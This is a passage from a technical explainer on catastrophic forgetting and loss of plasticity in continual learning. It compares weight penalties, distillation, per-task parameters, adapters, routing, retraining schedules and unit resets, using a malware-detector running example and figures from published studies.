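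| How the program computed importance | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| All possible labels, all old images | 84.9% | 972 s |
| All possible labels, 500 old images per task | 84.6% | 668 s |
| One label drawn from the model's predictions | 83.8% | 817 s |
| True label only | 83.3% | 817 s |
| True label only, gradients combined in batches before squaring | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No penalty | 69.5% | 627 s |

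van de Ven recommends the exact calculation, on a sample of the old data if necessary. The advantage over the shortcuts was at most 1.6 points, and each average has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the ranking is uncertain. The choice had a much larger effect on the best value of λ. On an easier benchmark of handwritten digits, all five methods reached about 99 per cent, but the batched one needed a strength orders of magnitude higher than the exact one. Combining gradients before squaring them lets opposite gradients cancel, which makes the importances smaller. An operator therefore can't copy a strength from a published paper without also copying the method of computing importance.

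A practical way to choose the penalty strength is to train several versions at different strengths and compare how well they detect old and new files at the same false-alarm rate. The strengths have to be close enough together to include one that works. In the alarm example, trying 0.1, 1 and 10 would miss every workable value, since A scores exactly 0.5 at a strength of 1. The comparison also requires archived test files, even though the training uses no old data.

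A poorly chosen penalty strength may explain some of EWC's worst results. In *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on seven language tasks. It averaged 22.7 with EWC and 36.5 without protection, which they attribute to poor estimates of the Fisher information. But the EWC model scored zero on the last task, which it could not have forgotten because no training followed it. This looks more like a failure to learn, perhaps because the penalty strength was unsuitable or training was unstable. Wiest tested another model of similar size on three tasks, two of them from the same seven, and found a small benefit, scoring 59.7 with EWC and 57.6 without it.

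### Adding new classes

Weight penalties are especially weak in class-incremental learning. Liu and Chang trained networks from scratch on 100 categories of photographs, one equal-sized group at a time, without storing old images. Besides EWC and SI, they tested memory aware synapses (MAS), which gives high importance to weights that strongly affect the network's outputs. The table shows accuracy on all 100 categories after training on the last group.

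| Method | 5 groups of 20 | 10 groups of 10 | 20 groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 20.8% | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| SI | 17.8% | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| MAS | 45.3% | 24.4% | 11.5% |
| EWC with reversed scores | 54.8% | 35.0% | 17.2% |

A network that recognized every image from the newest group and no others would get 20, 10 and 5 per cent of images right, almost exactly what EWC achieved. Reversing the scores helped a lot, so vanishing importances were part of the problem. But with 20 groups, the corrected version still got five out of six images wrong.

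Penalizing weight changes can also fail when the training data for an update contain only new classes. Suppose a classifier distinguishes ten malware families and an update adds an eleventh, using only files from the new family. The easiest way to lower the loss is to raise the new family's score for all files. The weights that produce this score didn't exist in the old version, so they have no importance values and changes to them aren't penalized. Even if the scores for the ten old families stay the same, the classifier will assign old files to the new family if its score is higher. To learn the boundary between old and new families, the classifier needs examples from both sides, or a good substitute for the missing ones. Detectors that only label files as malicious or benign avoid this problem because their updates normally include both kinds.

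### Errors over many updates

The penalty's estimate of the old loss becomes less reliable as updates accumulate. Wiest notes that EWC computes importance at the old weights and never revises it, although each weight's effect on the outputs changes as the other weights change. In another of Liu and Chang's experiments, a model that answers questions about images started with 67.9 per cent accuracy on its first task. With EWC, its accuracy on that task fell to 39.9 per cent after one more task and to 18.7 per cent after three.

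The operator must also choose where to centre the penalty after each update. Suppose the alarm's operator uses a plain penalty with a strength of 2 and trains on B in two successive months. If the second penalty is centred on the newest weights, A's score falls from 0.65 after the first update to 0.44 after the second, and the detector misses A. If the operator keeps the original penalty, centred on (0.5, 0.5), the second update doesn't change the weights, so A's score stays at 0.65.

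Kirkpatrick and colleagues allowed for a separate penalty for each past task. In *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2017), Ferenc Huszár objected that this counts the earliest data more than once. He said the probability argument supports a single penalty around the latest weights, with all the importances added together. In the alarm, this version would leave A at exactly 0.5 after the second month, because it counts B twice. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied in 2018 that their penalty was empirically valid.

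In both versions, the total penalty grows with each update. If every month's data gave a weight the same importance, with λ = 1 the thirty-sixth update would move that weight only a thirty-sixth of the way to the value that best fits that month. This is reasonable if old and new data deserve equal influence, since joint training would also settle near the average. But if the correct answers have changed, the detector adapts very slowly. *Life-long phishing attack detection using continual learning* reports that a phishing detector trained with EWC also struggled to maintain performance on old tasks as their number grew.

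Online EWC, a later variant, multiplies past importances by a decay factor at each update. With a factor of 0.9, the combined importance of the past never exceeds ten months' worth, so the detector can keep learning. But data from three years ago keep only about 2 per cent of their original importance, which leaves little protection if attackers revive a tactic they abandoned then.

### Penalizing changed outputs

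Weights matter only because of the outputs they produce, and very different weights can produce the same outputs. Learning without forgetting (LwF), which Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem introduced in 2016, therefore uses distillation. Before the update, the old model processes the new inputs, and training then penalizes the new model for departing from those outputs. A simple version is

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\overline{\lVert z(x') - z^*(x')\rVert^2}$$

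where z and z* are the new and old models' scores, x′ is a new input, and the bar denotes an average. Positive-congruent training uses a weighted version of this penalty.

LwF needs no importance estimates and doesn't assume that the weights stay close to their old values. However, it compares the new model with the old one only on new inputs. In the alarm, the old model scores B at 0.75, the false alarm that the operator wants to fix. The penalty pulls B's score back towards 0.75, and protects A only because the two patterns share weights. At λ = 1, training ends at the halfway point of naive fine-tuning, where both answers are correct. If the new data had included a file resembling A, the penalty would have protected A's score directly. In the Android malware tests by Ghiani and colleagues, many new apps probably resembled old ones, which may be why LwF did better than EWC and SI.

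### The case for penalties

Researchers who favour penalties point out that replay is sometimes impossible. Liu and Chang argue that privacy rules and limited resources can prevent an operator from storing examples, so direct comparisons with replay can be misleading. EWC's memory use also stays constant across updates if the operator combines the penalties.

A penalty can still require a lot of storage. For a detector with 100 million weights, the old weights and their importances take up 800 megabytes at four bytes per number. The same space would hold 200,000 old files, each stored as a list of 1,000 features. A penalty is therefore most clearly useful when the operator can't legally or practically keep the data, rather than when storage is scarce.

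Penalties can also supplement replay. When Sanders and Harang updated a malware detector with four successive months of data, EWC was somewhat better than a plain penalty, and replay was better than either. Combining EWC with replay worked best and came close to joint training.

One possible reason is that a penalty gives some protection to skills that the stored files don't represent. A small random store can easily miss a rare tactic, but an importance calculation over the whole archive always includes it. The rare tactic has little influence on the result, though, because importance is an average over all the old files. A penalty therefore mainly protects whatever was common, unless the operator gives rare tactics extra weight.

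## Giving each update its own parameters

A penalty reduces how much an update changes the old weights. A stricter approach freezes those weights and trains new ones, so the update cannot overwrite anything. The new system then contains the old version unchanged, but this helps only if the system still uses that version on the files that need it.

Suppose the operator of the two-weight alarm freezes the original weights, (0.5, 0.5), and trains a separate pair of correction weights on the benign program B. Training produces a correction of (−0.6, −0.3), the same change as in naive fine-tuning. If the system adds this correction for every file, the malicious pattern A scores 0.1 and gets through, although the original weights haven't changed. If it adds the correction only for files like B, it classifies both A and B correctly. Freezing the weights therefore preserves what the alarm learned,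 but the system must choose which parameters to use for each file.

### A new column for every task

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, designed a network that grows by one column per task. Each column is a complete network, which the system freezes after training. A new column reads the input and also receives signals from the layers of all earlier columns through lateral connections. Layer i of column k computes

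$$a_{k,i} = \max\left(0,\; W_{k,i}\,a_{k,i-1} + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} U_{k,j,i}\,a_{j,i-1}\right)$$

where a is a layer's list of outputs, W holds the column's own weights, U holds the lateral weights from each earlier column j, and the maximum replaces negative numbers with zero. The connections run only from old columns to new ones, so training a new column cannot change what an old one computes.

Rusu and colleagues tested the design on video games, comparing average scores during training with those of a network that learned only the target game. On a set of Atari games, networks with four columns averaged 141 per cent of that baseline, and ordinary fine-tuning averaged 133 per cent. The design therefore helped with new games about as much as fine-tuning did, without erasing the earlier skills.

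The drawback is size. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a matrix of about 16.8 million weights. If every lateral connection uses a full matrix, the tenth column needs its own matrix and nine lateral ones, or about 168 million weights. All ten columns need 55 matrices, or about 923 million weights. Rusu and colleagues found that new columns used only a fraction of their added capacity.

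### Reusing pruned weights

*PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) fits several tasks into a network of fixed size. After the network learns a task, PackNet sets the smallest 50 or 75 per cent of the weights in each layer to zero and retrains the rest to recover the lost accuracy. It then freezes the retrained weights and trains the zeroed ones on the next task, which can use the frozen weights but not alter them. To handle an input from an old task, PackNet applies a mask that switches off every weight added later.

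The PackNet experiments started with a classifier for 1,000 categories of photographs and added birds, cars and flowers as separate tasks. Pruning 75 per cent of the weights raised the error on the original categories from 28.4 to 30.9 per cent, and it stayed there as the new tasks were added. Under learning without forgetting, the distillation method, that error rose to 39.2 per cent. PackNet's errors on the new tasks were 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points higher than those of separate networks, but it needed only 595 megabytes, compared with 2,173 for the separate networks.

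The free weights eventually run out. If the program frees 75 per cent of the available weights each time, the first task keeps 4.2 million weights in the example matrix and the tenth keeps 315,000. The masks need at most four bits per weight for ten tasks, which adds 8.4 megabytes to the matrix's 67.

### Low-rank adapters

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, were looking for a cheaper way to fine-tune large language models. They freeze a weight matrix W₀ and learn a correction to it:

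$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For the example matrix, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, while A has r rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is a full-sized matrix, but training adjusts only r × (4,096 + 4,096) numbers. At a rank of r = 8, that is 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many as in the original matrix. An operator can store one such adapter for every update. Hu and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 with 100 adapters takes up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies.

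| Method | Weights for the tenth task | Total after ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate matrices | 16.8 million | 168 million |
| Progressive network, full lateral matrices | 168 million | 923 million |
| PackNet, freeing 75% each time | 0.3 million of the existing weights | 16.8 million, plus masks |
| LoRA, one rank-8 adapter per task | 65,536 | 17.4 million |

The operator can add BA to W₀ so that the model runs at its normal speed, and subtract it later to recover the original. But while the two are merged, the adapter affects every input, like the alarm's correction. Adapters also give little protection against forgetting if the operator keeps training the same one. Liu and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune a language model first to write summaries and then to complete code. The weights that mattered most for the two tasks then overlapped more than when separate copies of the model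 each learned one task.

*LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka, 2026) uses low-rank matrices for the lateral connections between progressive columns and gives each connection a learned gate that can shut it off. At rank 8, this would reduce the ten-column total in the example from 923 million to 171 million weights. On 12 simulated robot tasks, the gated network succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time, compared with 90.3 per cent for separately trained networks and 77.4 per cent for a progressive network with full lateral matrices. The progressive network with full matrices failed completely at two tasks and averaged 93 per cent on the other ten. Kushawaha and colleagues say that signals from unrelated columns can act as noise and disrupt learning. PackNet averaged 23.2 per cent and scored zero on seven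 tasks. It probably never learned those seven, since later training couldn't have overwritten its frozen weights.

### Choosing a module

Progressive networks and PackNet both require a label for the task each input belongs to. A scanner can identify a file as a Windows program or an Android app and use the matching module, but it has no label for the period the file's tactics come from.

When inputs arrive without task labels, a router has to choose which module to use. *Expert Gate* (2016) trains a small autoencoder for each task, a network that learns to reproduce that task's inputs. It runs each new input through every autoencoder and uses the module for the task whose autoencoder has the smallest error. Some deepfake detectors also choose a module by the apparent source of an image.

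Routers are often wrong. *MoTE* (2025) reports that its method identified the correct task for 60 to 89 per cent of test images, depending on the benchmark. Suppose each malware module is frozen, so it forgets nothing, and catches 95 per cent of the malware it was trained on but only 40 per cent of other malware. If the router is right 89 per cent of the time, the system catches 0.89 × 95 + 0.11 × 40, or about 89 per cent of malware. If the router is right 60 per cent of the time, the system catches 73 per cent.

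A router can also forget if later updates retrain it. *SAME* (2026) kept the modules and features for the first task frozen and found that changes to the router alone reduced accuracy on that task by up to 2.1 per cent. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect more forgetting on routes that carry many kinds of old input.

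One remedy is to build a router that never needs retraining. *Latent-LoRA* (2026) fits a separate statistical model to each task's training data, using features that stay fixed, and sends each input mainly to the adapters whose training data it most resembles. Across four test settings, its forgetting score was at most 0.73, compared with 3.41 to 17.23 for O-LoRA, an earlier adapter method. However, forgetting scores don't count inputs that the router misdirected from the start. *Beyond Routing Saturation* (2026) also keeps each task's adapter frozen, and attributes most of the remaining gap between using its router and using true task labels to errors in choosing and mixing adapters.

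*Dynamical Adapter Fusion* (2026) avoids choosing between adapters by merging them all into one. But if each update changes the merged adapter, the old outputs can change too, so freezing the original model no longer guarantees that the model keeps its old skills.

Some systems can detect when they have chosen the wrong parameters. Kushawaha and colleagues used a frozen language model to choose among the robot's columns from short descriptions of their skills. In one test, there was no column for opening a drawer, so the system tried the columns for opening a door and for reaching. When both failed, it trained a new one. A malware detector usually gets no such signal, because its output for a missed virus is the same as for a benign file.

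### How false alarms add up

The operator can avoid routing by running every module and raising an alarm if any of them does. Old detections then survive every update, provided that the old modules and their thresholds stay the same. But each module also contributes its own false alarms. If each of m modules raises a false alarm on a share q of benign files, and their errors are independent, the combined rate is

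$$1 - (1-q)^m$$

With ten modules at 1 per cent each, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. With a new module every month for three years, it would be 30 per cent. The rate for ten modules could range from 1 per cent, if they all made the same mistakes, to 10 per cent, if their mistakes never overlapped.

Suppose that one file in a hundred is malicious and the ten modules together catch all the malware. Out of 10,000 files, they would correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag about 950, so only about one alarm in ten would be real. To bring the combined false-alarm rate back to 1 per cent, the operator would have to limit each module's rate to about 0.1 per cent, and the stricter thresholds would miss more malware. Requiring two modules to agree would instead reduce the combined rate to about 0.4 per cent, but the system would miss any old tactic that only one module recognizes.

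Running every module also preserves old mistakes. If the operator of the two-weight alarm adds a corrected module but keeps the original running, the benign program B still triggers the alarm, because under this rule new modules can add detections but can't cancel a false alarm.

A related problem in classifiers is that scores from separately trained modules may not be comparable. *Integrating Task-Specific and Universal Adapters for Pre-Trained Model-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) shows an adapter mistaking a golden retriever for a lion, and adds a shared adapter to reduce such errors. In one test in *The Geometry Is the Memory* (2026), running several shortlisted adapters and taking the highest score gave 68.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.8 per cent for choosing a single adapter.

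### Updating a few memory slots

Another approach is to choose a small set of existing parameters for each piece of new information. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) did this with a 1.3-billion-parameter language model with a memory layer. The layer contains a million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers. For each token, each of four lookup heads finds the 32 slots that match best, and the model combines their contents.

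Training all the slots that a new fact uses still causes forgetting, because some of them also serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore rank slots by

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \times \log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

Here c(i) is the number of times the current training batch uses slot i, |B| is the number of background batches of general text (1,000 in the main experiments), and b(i) is the number of those batches that use it. A slot used in every background batch scores zero, while one used in only nine has its share of use multiplied by about 4.6. The program trains only the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

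In the main test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another. With the sparse method, which trained 500 slots per step, its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 11 per cent, compared with 89 per cent after full fine-tuning and 71 per cent with LoRA. The sparse method used a simpler form of gradient descent than the other two, but Lin and colleagues report that it still forgot less, though by a smaller margin, when all three used the same optimizer. In a second test, on 1,824 Wikipedia passages, the sparse method learned as much as the others and again forgot less.

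These tests don't show what would happen over years of updates. If every fact needed 500 slots of its own, 2,000 facts would fill the memory. Many facts need fewer, and three that the researchers examined needed only 25 to 100, but a long enough sequence of updates would still have to reuse some slots. The background counts also stay fixed during training, so they protect slots that general text uses but don't identify slots that hold facts from earlier updates. An operator could recompute the counts with each update's data included, but would have to keep a sample of that data. Lin and colleagues say that harder tasks and larger models remain to be tested.

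Their method also requires a model with memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds these layers to existing pretrained models and reports little forgetting. It also tests another rule for choosing slots, which retains more old knowledge on some tasks but can limit new learning.

### Parts that learn at different speeds

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google (2025) propose separating parameters by how often they change. They describe an ordinary language model as having two extremes, with attention layers that respond to every new token and stored weights that don't change after training. Their Hope architecture adds levels in between. Fast-changing blocks adapt quickly but soon lose what they learn, while slower blocks keep information longer, so the model may be able to recover lost information from them.

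To test this, they modified two Llama 3 language models and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then learned to classify text as new categories arrived, on three datasets with 70 to 150 categories each. Hope was more accurate than EWC, ordinary learning from examples in the prompt, and a method with a separate external learner. The comparison didn't include replay or joint training, so it doesn't show how close Hope came to the best achievable performance.

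In another test, the models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang into English from material supplied while they were running. When they studied the languages in sequence, an ordinary model lost almost everything it had learned. Hope with three extra memory levels nearly matched the ordinary model's results from studying each language separately. But two languages make a very short sequence, and the test did not involve repeated retraining. Behrouz and colleagues say that forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network with limited capacity must discard some information to make room for more.

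A model that keeps changing while in use is also harder to check. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told an IBM publication that developers rely on fixed weights to build trust: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." He warned that a continuously learning model might behave differently for different users. The operator of a malware detector would have to repeat the tests on archived files as the weights changed, because last week's results would come from a slightly different model.

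### Signatures as a fixed memory

Antivirus programs already have a form of memory that new training can't overwrite, which is a list of exact signatures of known malware. Each signature is a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. The scanner computes the hash of each file it receives and raises an alarm if that hash is on the list. Adding an entry doesn't affect the others, so the scanner will recognize a listed file for as long as the operator keeps its entry. With a good hash function, two different files almost never share a hash, so even a very long list adds almost no false alarms unless somebody lists a benign file by mistake. AV-TEST receives 450,000 new samples each day. At 32 bytes per hash, a list covering three years of them would take up about 16 gigabytes.

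But changing a single byte of a file gives it a new hash. Rules that look for a particular sequence of instructions can tolerate changes elsewhere in the file, but they fail if the attacker rewrites that sequence. In the two-weight example, a list containing A's exact features, (1, 1), would always catch A but would miss a variant with features (1, 0.9). The original detector scores that variant 0.95 and catches it. After naive fine-tuning on B, the detector scores it 0.08 and, like the list, misses it.

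## Retraining from scratch or continuing from old weights

A common way to address forgetting is to discard the old network at each update and train a new one on all the data collected so far. The new network has no old skills to overwrite, but how well it learns those skills depends on whether the operator has kept the old data and how much weight they get in training.

Suppose the operator of the two-weight alarm keeps both the malicious pattern A and the benign program B, and retrains from weights of (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1. If A and B count equally, the alarm catches A from the fifth step onwards. If A counts a tenth as much as B, the alarm misses A until the 318th step. Both runs eventually reach the same weights, (−1, 2), but if the operator stopped the second run after 100 steps, the released alarm would miss A even though A was in the training data throughout.

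Because an abandoned tactic's share of the archive keeps shrinking, the operator may have to give its files extra weight.

*A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts* (2024) points out that a system that only accumulates experience gets worse when drift makes some of it irrelevant, while one that only discards experience fails when old conditions return.

### Rolling windows

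An operator can limit the size of the archive by retraining from scratch on only the last few months. With a six-month window and monthly retraining, a tactic last seen in May is still in the training data for October's version but not for November's, so November's network has no examples of it to learn from.

*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes retraining at fixed intervals from retraining when a drift detector detects a change in the data. Neither schedule solves catastrophic forgetting. A drift detector compares current data with the training data, so it doesn't show whether the model has lost a skill that current data don't require.

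Retraining from scratch on a rolling window also loses a benefit of continued training. When the two-weight alarm trained alternately on A and B, it eventually caught A even just after training on B. An alarm that restarts from small random weights each time loses the progress it made in earlier rounds. If it starts at (0.1, 0.1) and trains only on B, it ends at (−0.02, 0.04) and gives A a score of 0.02, however many times A has appeared before.

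A model takes longer to relearn a returning pattern if the pattern is complex. *Recall or Relearn?* (2026) studied models that make predictions from labelled rows of data supplied as context. When the context held only the most recent rows, it lost patterns that later returned. Simple patterns, built from five cluster centres, took 50 rows to learn, while patterns with 100 centres took more than 1,000. At those rates, a malware detector could need anywhere from 50 to more than 1,000 confirmed infections before it works again.

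Woźniak and Klonowski (2026), in *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift*, update a rolling-window model without retraining it from scratch. They remove the influence of outdated examples from the existing weights and then train on the new ones. On streams of images, they report results competitive with ordinary window retraining, using less computation. This is useful if the old examples have become misleading. If they are still valid, as with old viruses that are still malicious, the model can lose the ability to detect them, just as it can with ordinary window retraining.

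### What each schedule costs

Suppose an operator receives one unit of data a month and makes the same number of passes through every training set. The table shows the total data processed under six schedules.

| Schedule | After 24 months | After 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| New data only, monthly | 24 | 60 |
| New data and an equal amount of replay, monthly | 47 | 119 |
| Replay monthly, but full retraining every twelfth month | 79 | 289 |
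| Full retraining every third month, no updates between | 108 | 630 |
| Six-month rolling window, monthly | 129 | 345 |
| Full retraining, monthly | 300 | 1,830 |

Replay takes 47 units over two years rather than 48, because the first month has no old data to replay. Full monthly retraining takes n(n + 1)/2 units after n months. *Efficient Data-Parallel Continual Learning with Asynchronous Distributed Rehearsal Buffers* (2024) measured the same pattern. Training time grew quadratically with the number of tasks for retraining from scratch and linearly for replay. Replay's accuracy came close to that of retraining from scratch.

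These totals leave out labelling and testing. They also assume that a new network needs as many passes through the data as one that continues from old weights. If continuing from old weights took fewer passes, an operator could train on the whole archive for less.

### Warm starts

Starting from the previous version's weights is called a warm start. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained image classifiers on half of a dataset and then on the full dataset, and compared them with networks trained on the full dataset from random weights. The table shows accuracy on images held out of training, for two versions of gradient descent, SGD and Adam.

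| Dataset and model | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer network, SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer network, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 18-layer network, Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN, 18-layer network, Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression, SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |

The warm-started networks fitted the training images as well as the networks trained from scratch did, but generalized less well to new images. They hadn't forgotten the first half of the data, because it was still in the training set. When Ash and Adams added 1,000 images at a time, the gap widened as the data accumulated. Even a few passes through the first half made generalization somewhat worse.

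Different learning rates and batch sizes could close the gap between warm-started and randomly initialized networks, but the warm-started networks then took about as long to train. Their final weights also had little correlation with the weights they started from.

Ash and Adams found that new images produced much larger gradients than images the network had already learned. Their remedy, shrink and perturb, changes every weight before the next round of training:

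$$\theta_i \leftarrow \lambda\theta_i + \text{noise}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

In a simple network with three layers and λ = 0.6, shrinking the weights multiplies the output scores by 0.6³, or about 0.22. If the correct class for a familiar image led the only other class by 5 points, its lead falls to 1.08 and its probability falls from 99.3 to 74.6 per cent. The order of the classes stays the same, but the error rises about 38-fold, so the image again has a substantial influence on training. In the test with 1,000 images at a time, λ = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as random starts and much faster training.

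These experiments used no data augmentation (random changes to the training images) or learning-rate schedules, both standard in practice, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) cites a 2024 study of image classifiers in which the gap after ten rounds of warm-started training was negligible when each round included all the old data, and about 17 percentage points when the rounds included none of it.

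The savings also depend on the training procedure. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) found that a plain warm start converged about as slowly as a random start, but a modified training procedure matched the accuracy of full retraining with 2.7 times less computation.

### Loss of plasticity

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when training continues for much longer. In the first test, a network learned to distinguish two categories of photographs from 1,200 small images, making 250 passes through them. It then moved on to another pair of categories, continuing through thousands of pairs. The tasks didn't get harder, and each test covered only the current pair, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was getting worse at learning.

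The networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early pairs, but by the 2,000th pair they did little better than a linear model, and some did worse. Unlike catastrophic forgetting, which lowers performance on old data, this loss of plasticity lowers performance on new data, even after the network has trained on them.

The second test resembled full retraining with warm starts. An 18-layer network learned 100 categories, five at a time, with all the old categories kept in the training data. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same categories. After 40 categories it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower.

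In a third test, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk from its own experience, using a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. The floor's friction changed every two million steps, and the robot did worse and worse after the first change. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed.

Many units in these networks had become dormant, meaning they were almost never active. A typical unit outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If the sum is negative for every training example, the gradient for the unit's incoming weights is also zero, so gradient descent can't reactivate it. In an earlier preprint from the same group, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), up to a quarter of the units had died after 800 tasks at one learning rate.

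Growing weights can also slow learning. *SingularClip* (2026) explains that in networks whose output doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights, doubling the weights halves the gradients. The same learning rate then changes the weights by only a quarter as much relative to their size. But *AltNet* (2025) says the precise cause of plasticity loss remains unknown.

An operator can't rule out plasticity loss just because updates are infrequent. Dohare and colleagues say it may not occur at all over a small number of tasks, and a detector updated monthly would take 167 years to reach 2,000 updates. But in the test with 100 categories, the network fell behind after only eight additions, with 200 passes through the data for each.

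### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few little-used units with new ones during training. At each step:

1. The program takes an ordinary gradient step and adds one to each unit's age.
2. It updates each unit's utility, which estimates how much the unit contributes to the next layer:

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|$$

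Here h is the unit's output and the w_k are its outgoing weights.

3. In each layer, it counts the units older than a set age, multiplies the number by a small replacement rate, and adds the result to a running total.
4. When the total exceeds one, it picks the eligible unit with the lowest utility. It gives that unit new random incoming weights, sets its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero, and subtracts one from the total.

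The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb the network's outputs before it has learned anything, and a minimum age protects it from immediate replacement. In a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 0.00001, the program replaces about one unit every 200 steps.

Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity in the test with 100 categories, reaching a final accuracy of 76.1 per cent. It also did best on the pairs of photographs, where a penalty on large weights and the shrink-and-perturb method worked well too.

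Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, that replacing whole units worked less well in small networks and in networks with layer normalization, a standard component of language models. They proposed resetting individual weights that have little effect on the loss. This worked in all four of their small test networks, but only partly in a vision transformer, a more modern kind of image classifier. Without resets, the transformer finished nearly 10 per cent behind one trained from scratch. Changing its layer normalization reduced the gap to 4 per cent, and resetting weights narrowed it further but didn't close it.

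Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, also got poor results from resetting units, including with continual backpropagation. Their own method adjusts all the weights before each update. It replaces each weight matrix W with

$$W(W^{\top}W)^{-1/2}$$

which is the closest matrix to W whose columns are perpendicular and of length one. If the old matrix amplified some combinations of inputs fourfold and shrank others to a tenth, the new one treats them equally. The adjustment added less than 1 per cent to training time and usually matched or beat other resets in their tests. Full resets caused a sharp temporary drop in image classifiers, and in a small language model they did worse than simply continuing. All of these tests assumed that the old data were still available.

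### How resets can cause forgetting

Without old data, methods that preserve plasticity can erase old skills. Suppose one unit in a malware detector responds only to a family that attackers have stopped using. Its output on current files is zero, so the utility that continual backpropagation assigns to it falls by 1 per cent per step. After 500 steps, the utility is below 1 per cent of its original value, and the algorithm is likely to replace the unit. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Farias and Jozefiak, 2025) describes a method that resets units that have effectively stopped firing, so it would also reset this one.

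Shrink and perturb has a similar risk. Suppose the two-weight alarm starts with the correct weights, (−1, 2), and the operator multiplies them by 0.6 before each of two updates on B alone. B still scores 0, its target, so training leaves the shrunken weights unchanged. A's score falls from 1 to 0.6 and then to 0.36, and the alarm misses A. Ash and Adams avoided this by including all the old data in each round.

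The reverse can happen too, since accumulated penalties on weight changes slow new learning.

A network that keeps its ability to learn can still forget. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an agent that kept its ability to learn while cycling through a series of video games. In all but two easy games, it fell further and further behind an agent that trained on the same game without interruption. *Utility-based Perturbed Gradient Descent* (2023) describes a method meant to prevent both forgetting and loss of plasticity by protecting useful weights and disrupting less useful ones. But a weight that matters only for a malware family that no longer appears will seem useless unless the program also measures usefulness on old files.

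### Is forgetting curable?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who co-developed the continual backpropagation algorithm, is more optimistic. According to the summary of a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast episode, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind that algorithm.

The published experiments don't show this. In the experiment with pairs of photographs, Dohare and colleagues never tested the network on earlier pairs. In the experiment with 100 categories, they kept all the old images in the training data to study plasticity instead of forgetting. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, who include Sutton, say there is no evidence that their reset methods prevent forgetting and that the methods probably make it worse. They suggest also measuring utility on data from earlier tasks and combining resets with replay,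 but they didn't test this.

Sutton's broader plan may offer another route. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes a proposed system in which every weight has its own learned step size. Small steps could protect weights that old skills depend on, but separate step sizes aren't enough in the two-weight alarm. Training on B pushes both weights down from (0.5, 0.5), so A scores at most 0.25 once B reaches 0, whatever the two step sizes are. The proposed system also creates new features, which might keep A and B apart, so this example doesn't refute Sutton's claim. A real test would be to train such a system on a long sequence of tasks without old data, then test it on the earliest ones.

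### Choosing a schedule

Full retraining is the better choice if the operator has kept the old files, their labels are still correct, and updates are infrequent enough that the operator can afford it. It is also the safest way to remove the effects of mislabelled files, because the new network is never trained on the wrong labels. However, it is expensive, and the new starting weights cause random negative flips.

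If updates have to be frequent, continuing from the old weights with replay is usually more practical. The operator can check for loss of plasticity by occasionally training a new network on the whole archive and comparing the two on the newest files at the same false-alarm rate. If the new network does clearly better and passes the tests on old files, it should replace the old one. Training a new network once a year brings the two-year total in the cost table to 79 units, about a quarter of the total for full monthly retraining. Resets such as shrink and perturb take less compute, but they are a suitable alternative only if the training that follows includes old data.

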